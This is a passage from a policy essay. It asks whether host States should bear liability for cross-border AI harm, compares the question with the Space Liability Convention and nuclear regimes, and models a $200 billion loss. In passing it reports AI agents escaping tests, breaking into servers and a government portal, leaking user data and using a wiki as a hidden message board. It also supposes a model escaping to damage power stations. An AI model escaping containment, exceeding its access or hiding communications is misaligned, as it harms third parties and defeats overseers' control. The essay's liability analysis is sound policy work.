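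## Would host States accept such liability, and would it make AI safer

An AI liability treaty would achieve little unless the states most likely to pay joined it. The United States would have been a host State in all three incidents of 2026, so it would have the most to lose. It was in a similar position in the early 1960s, when it carried out most of the world's launches, yet it was the first country to propose a treaty on liability for space accidents.

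### Why the space powers agreed

Reis, the chief American negotiator from 1967, writes in *Some Reflection on the Liability Convention for Outer Space* (1978) that the basic US aim was prompt and fair payment for US citizens hurt by other countries' rockets and satellites. The Outer Space Treaty would already make launching States liable in principle, but the Americans thought a claim based on one general sentence was unlikely to bring in any money.

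Supporters of a more detailed treaty wanted victims to receive compensation without having to prove fault, ideally enough to restore them to their earlier position. They also wanted claimants to be able to skip the launching State's courts, and an international commission to give impartial advice if talks dragged on.

The Soviet Union showed little interest at first and preferred to let Hungary make the proposals throughout the eight years of negotiation. The table compares an early Hungarian draft, as Reis describes it, with the final treaty.

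| Issue | Hungarian draft | Liability Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute liability | Yes, except for natural disasters | Yes, with no such exception |
| Law that sets the compensation | The launching State's own law | International law, justice and equity |
| Damage from unlawful activity | The launching State loses its defences | Much the same |
| Disputed claims | A committee of arbitration based on "parity" | A three-member commission, usually without binding power |

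Reis considered the treaty an American success, though he admitted that readers might discount his opinion because he had negotiated it. The table mostly supports him, but the Americans gave up a lot on how disputed claims would be settled. In 1962 they wanted the World Court to decide them, according to *Air Force Role in Developing Outer Space Law*, a history of the service's part in the negotiations, but nine years later they accepted awards that a government could ignore.

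Canada tried to strengthen this part of the treaty on 8 November 1971 by proposing a new paragraph that would let any party promise, at any time, to treat awards as binding. The sponsors put a similar option in the accompanying resolution instead, and Canada withdrew its amendment (UN General Assembly, *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*, 1971). Several other governments said they would have preferred binding awards in every case.

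Reis does not explain why the Soviet Union finally accepted absolute liability. One likely reason is that no outsider could force it to pay. It also had its own citizens to protect, and most rockets in the early years were American.

A trade over astronauts probably helped too. In 1967 the US Defense Department noted that countries with space programmes cared about getting their astronauts back, while the others cared more about liability. It wanted the United States to keep its bargaining power until the astronaut question was settled. The space powers got their side of the trade first, in the 1968 Rescue and Return Agreement. The liability talks then reached an impasse, which India tried to break by hosting the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium and Hungary in New Delhi in March 1969. Reis thought there might have been no treaty without that effort.

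The American military worried about the cost. In May 1962 an Air Force lawyer, Colonel John Latella, advised that if the United States accepted absolute liability, there should be a limit on damages. A 1964 State Department paper also called a limit necessary but did not suggest a figure, and the final treaty sets no limit. The Air Force also feared that the word "procures" might make the United States liable when another country launched a missile bought from an American supplier. By 1970 the American delegation's instructions mentioned none of these concerns.

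The negotiators probably expected serious accidents to be rare, and so far they have been right.

### How many of those conditions hold for AI

The leading frontier AI developers are in very few countries, mainly the United States and China. This should make a treaty easier to negotiate, because a few governments could settle the main points, as four tried to do in New Delhi.

The motive the United States had in 1962 also still applies. American and Chinese models could each damage hospitals in the other country. The United States might gain more than most countries from a rule covering foreign models, because its companies own so many of the computers that a model might break into.

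In the 1960s the two space powers ran their own launch programmes, so they were promising to pay mainly for their own accidents. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a study of compensation for AI harm across borders, that private companies with large commercial interests now drive AI development. A finance ministry would find it harder to accept unlimited liability for a private company such as OpenAI than for a state agency such as NASA.

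Other countries also have no obvious source of leverage comparable to the return of stranded astronauts. Host States want foreign customers for their models and foreign sites for their data centres, and other countries could demand a liability treaty in return for access. But a government that shut out the best American models would hurt its own businesses, whereas returning an astronaut was little burden.

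The largest difference is that an AI treaty would be expected to produce more claims. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists further incidents that OpenAI has admitted since the Hugging Face breach: its agents took over a German wiki to use as a hidden message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and broke into a non-public Medicare portal run by the Australian government. Australia would not have had the nationality problem that would keep Hugging Face out of a treaty claim. An AI treaty based on the Liability Convention might have produced two or three claims in a few months, compared with one in more than fifty years under the Convention itself, although the sums would have been small.

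### The case for making the state pay

The best argument for liability without fault is that negligence can be hard for a foreign victim to prove. A Lawfare article explains that if only the negligence standard applies, a developer owes compensation only if it failed to take reasonable care. To decide that, courts look at expert opinion, safety laws and what careful companies normally do. A Portuguese warehouse owner would have to gather this evidence about a test run inside a locked laboratory in California.

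Reis made the same argument about rockets, writing that victims would have no practical chance of proving a launching authority negligent. The argument applies at least as well to AI, because even the developer may be unable to explain why its model acted as it did.

But this is an argument for liability without fault, which a law could impose on the developer alone. Tran finds that scholars largely accept compensation without proof of fault for AI harm and mainly disagree about whether governments should underwrite it. Supporters of host-state liability therefore need further reasons.

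Foreign victims may have no practical way to claim compensation from the developer. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can probably sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. If the local company has no money, the patients may get nothing. Under a launching-state rule, their government could claim directly from the United States, but the patients would depend on their government's willingness to act.

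Another reason is that the worst accidents could cost more than any company has. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes a different solution to this problem. It argues that courts cannot usefully hold a developer liable after a catastrophe too large to insure, so they should make the developer pay for creating the risk when its system does some smaller harm of a similar kind. A company whose model shut down one hospital's computers, for instance, would pay extra because the same failure could have hit a thousand hospitals. This could deter companies before a disaster, but unlike a state guarantee, it would not compensate victims afterward.

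Liability for damage gives a government a reason to supervise, although the history of space licensing only modestly supports this. The FAA estimates the losses a launch could cause third parties, but no AI regulator is known to make comparable estimates.

### What host States require now

None of the main host States appears to require developers to get a licence before training or testing a frontier model, or to insure against harm to foreigners. Their existing rules mostly cover other matters.

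In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order in 2023 that aimed to set industry standards, but the Trump administration revoked it. California's governor vetoed a bill on the most capable models in September 2024 (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A year later, the state passed a narrower law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside audits at the federal level depend on companies' voluntary promises.

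The European Union goes further. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but not to hold liability insurance. The EU has also revised its rules on defective products to cover software, so an injured person need not prove the maker's negligence. Under these rules the company pays, and its home state owes nothing. Tran notes that a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made some claims easier to prove, was never adopted.

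China has something closer to a licence. A company that wants to offer generative AI to the public there may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These rules mostly concern the content a system gives its users. They do not apply to a model that a company is only testing internally, and all three incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

Some developers may choose to buy insurance. Tran reports that major insurers are trying out policies for financial losses caused by chatbot errors. A policy that pays an airline when its chatbot invents a discount is very different from one that covers damage to a power grid.

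If the United States accepted host-state liability tomorrow, it would have no licence that it could make conditional on insurance or a promise to reimburse the government. A treaty that let each government set up a licensing system at its own pace could leave taxpayers bearing the risk for years.

### The case against

AI harm may be common and much harder to trace than falling space debris, which is rare and which investigators can often trace. Tran argues that a flaw in one general-purpose model can spread to many products that other companies build on it, in several countries at once. Suppose the medical chatbot harms 300 patients in six countries. The American developer could blame the local company's retraining, and the local company could blame a clinic that ignored its instructions. Six foreign ministries would then have to argue about what caused each patient's illness.

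A minimum claim size would keep most of these disputes away from diplomats. If the treaty covered only accidents that caused at least $50 million in damage, patients with smaller losses would need courts or an insurance scheme. This would make the treaty manageable but exclude most of the people AI is likely to hurt.

Liability could also make a government less honest. A state that owes nothing can help investigators without risking a payout, but one that might owe $5 billion has a reason to let its company describe the evidence as secret. The Soviet Union took eight weeks to give Canada basic details about the reactor on Cosmos 954, although it had already accepted absolute liability. In an AI case, the developer often holds the only records, so withholding them could defeat the claim. The duty to keep and disclose test records would have to bind the state as well as the company.

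Host States may also see little to gain. Tran expects competition between the United States and China to create distrust and make any agreement on liability or insurance difficult. Each might suspect the other would hide its own accidents while claiming compensation for its rival's. The treaties on nuclear power plants had related problems. Until the late 1980s the two main systems operated separately, so an accident in a member of one did not automatically create liability towards victims in a member of the other. Governments also argued about whether a country with few or no reactors should help pay for its neighbours' larger and riskier ones. Countries with no frontier AI developers would probably ask the same question about a shared AI fund.

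The objection about public money is harder to answer. Tran warns that state backing could let companies keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses, and could encourage governments to compete by weakening their rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines regardless of fault. This was easy to justify because the vaccines protected everybody, whereas a chatbot subscription mostly benefits the subscriber.

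Tran makes an exception where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. AISI's test fits that description because Britain chose the task and opened the internet connection. British taxpayers would therefore have had little reason to complain if asked to pay. For purely private tests, a host State could charge the developer for its guarantee.

Liability does not help with the worst outcomes. Druzin and colleagues are concerned with AI that causes human extinction, after which there would be nobody to compensate. Even after a disaster that killed ten million people, a claims process could do little, because the host State might be among the victims or might refuse to pay. The Liability Convention has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it cannot stop a dangerous launch.

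### What general international law already asks

Even a host State that signs no liability treaty owes other States due diligence, so it must take reasonable measures to prevent serious harm from AI developers on its territory. Which measures are reasonable depends partly on what its government knew. Before July 2026 the United States could have argued that nobody expected a model to escape from a test and break into another company's servers, but it can't easily argue that now. If a similar test damaged a Danish port in 2027, Denmark could point to the companies' published reports and ask what American officials had done about them. The incidents therefore strengthen a later claim, even though they may not have supported one themselves.

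Denmark would still need good evidence of serious harm. Paul Dembling, a former general counsel of NASA, wrote in the same journal as Reis that the Trail Smelter case required "clear and convincing proof" of material damage. Denmark would also have to show what a reasonable government would have done differently. No treaty sets a standard for supervising AI tests, and the United States could answer that no other country did much better.

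Druzin and colleagues think states already have a more demanding duty. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under it, governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a threat of serious and irreversible harm. Combined with the human right to life, the principle would oblige states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is.

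The argument is appealing because governments would have to act before anyone is hurt, but its legal basis is less secure. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so a farmer in Kenya would have trouble relying on them against the United States. And a duty to regulate does not specify how much regulation is enough, so a government could pass a weak law and say that it had complied.

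Koh and Walton (2026) also put regulation first. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, they argue that warnings from the heads of technology companies demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. New international rules could avoid the doubts about whether a duty already exists, but only for the states that accept them. Host States that resist a liability treaty might prefer regulation because it would not expose them to a bill of unknown size, but they might also fear that it would slow their companies down.

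Tran focuses more on what happens after an accident. The study compares AI with vaccines, financial crises and nuclear power, and concludes that AI will probably need several layers of compensation, but it does not recommend a particular treaty. Its most detailed example is the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, which provides at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's country and €300 million from the member states together. Victims claim against the operator alone and do not have to prove fault.

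Tran doubts that AI law could easily copy this arrangement. A nuclear plant has one operator, usually with plenty of money. An AI product may involve the original model's developer, a company that retrained it and a small firm that sells it, and placing all liability on the small firm would be pointless. When governments drafted the nuclear rule, Germany and Austria objected for a different reason: making the operator pay for everything let other careless companies escape liability. An AI treaty could meet both objections by making the frontier developer pay first and letting it recover money from any company whose carelessness contributed to the harm.

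The table compares what each approach would offer a victim with what a launching-state rule would offer.

| Approach | What it would add to the space model | What the space model would add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | It already binds every state, and it requires prevention | Payment even if the host State was careful |
| Druzin and colleagues | A duty to act on uncertain risks before any harm | A right to compensation and a way to claim it |
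| Koh and Walton | International regulation to prevent harm | A state that must pay when prevention fails |
| Layers like those Tran describes | Money set aside in advance, and one place to claim | A state liable for the full loss, with no cap |

These can be combined. Denmark would be best off if the United States had to both supervise its developers and pay when supervision failed. The space treaties already impose both duties.

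### A $200 billion loss

Suppose a model escapes from an American developer's test and damages control equipment in power stations and factories across twenty other countries. Repairs and destroyed stock come to $200 billion. If the United States had accepted host-state liability without a cap, it would owe those countries the full amount, even if nobody could show that the developer was careless.

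In this example, the developer takes in about $70 billion a year and makes no operating profit, roughly the position of a leading specialist AI company in late 2026. We assume that American law requires it to carry $1 billion of insurance, a little more than the nuclear operator's layer under the Paris Convention, and to contribute up to $19 billion of its own money.

| Who pays | Amount | Share of the loss |
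|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| The developer | $19 billion | 9.5% |
| The United States | $180 billion | 90% |

The developer's share is more than a quarter of its annual revenue, so the developer would have to borrow the money or sell stock. The government's share is more than $500 for every person in the United States. If the government recovered this by taking 5 per cent of the developer's revenue each year, it would need 51 years, without counting interest. If it demanded the money at once, it would bankrupt the company, recover much less, and might lose a developer it considered important to national security.

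Existing compensation schemes are far too small to cover such a loss. The three layers of compensation under the Paris Convention total about $1.7 billion, less than 1 per cent of the loss. The insurance and promised federal payments for a large American space launch would cover a little over 2 per cent.

A smaller host State could not pay. If the developer had been based in a country with an annual income of $100 billion, the victims would have had a valid legal claim but received very little money, unless the training link made a richer country liable too.

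Congress would be very unlikely to accept unlimited liability on this scale. Someone would almost certainly revive the Air Force's old demand for a cap, and this time it would probably succeed. If the cap were $20 billion, victims in this example would receive an average of ten cents on the dollar. The treaty could require that deaths and injuries be compensated first, with the remainder divided among owners of damaged property. Victims would still bear most of the loss, but they may be better off receiving ten cents on the dollar without having to prove fault than suing a bankrupt company.

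Host States would probably also insist, as in 1971, that awards not be binding, and they would have much more reason to reject an award of $20 billion than one of $6 million.

The effect on safety depends on how the government's expected cost compares with what it hopes to gain from AI. If an accident of this size has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the uncapped $180 billion layer costs taxpayers an average of $180 million a year. At one in 100, it costs $1.8 billion. Nobody has the data to say which probability is closer to the truth. If the developer pays no fee for the guarantee, it receives a subsidy equal to the taxpayers' expected cost.

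Even the higher figure would not make a government slow down a technology it thinks its economy and army depend on, but it should be enough to justify cheap precautions. If spending $50 million a year on inspectors to check that test computers have no internet connection halved the risk, the government would save $90 million a year on the lower estimate and $900 million on the higher one. If liability were capped at $20 billion and insurance and the developer covered all of it, the government would save nothing, so a treaty meant to encourage supervision should make the state pay part of the bill.

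The developer also needs a reason to be careful about losses above its own $20 billion. The state could charge a fee for its guarantee and raise the fee after every near miss, which would put Noema's idea into practice without a lawsuit. A company whose model had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test might pay twice as much the following year, even if the model had damaged nothing. Companies would then have a reason to hide near misses, so the fee should rise much more for one that an inspector finds than for one that the company reports.
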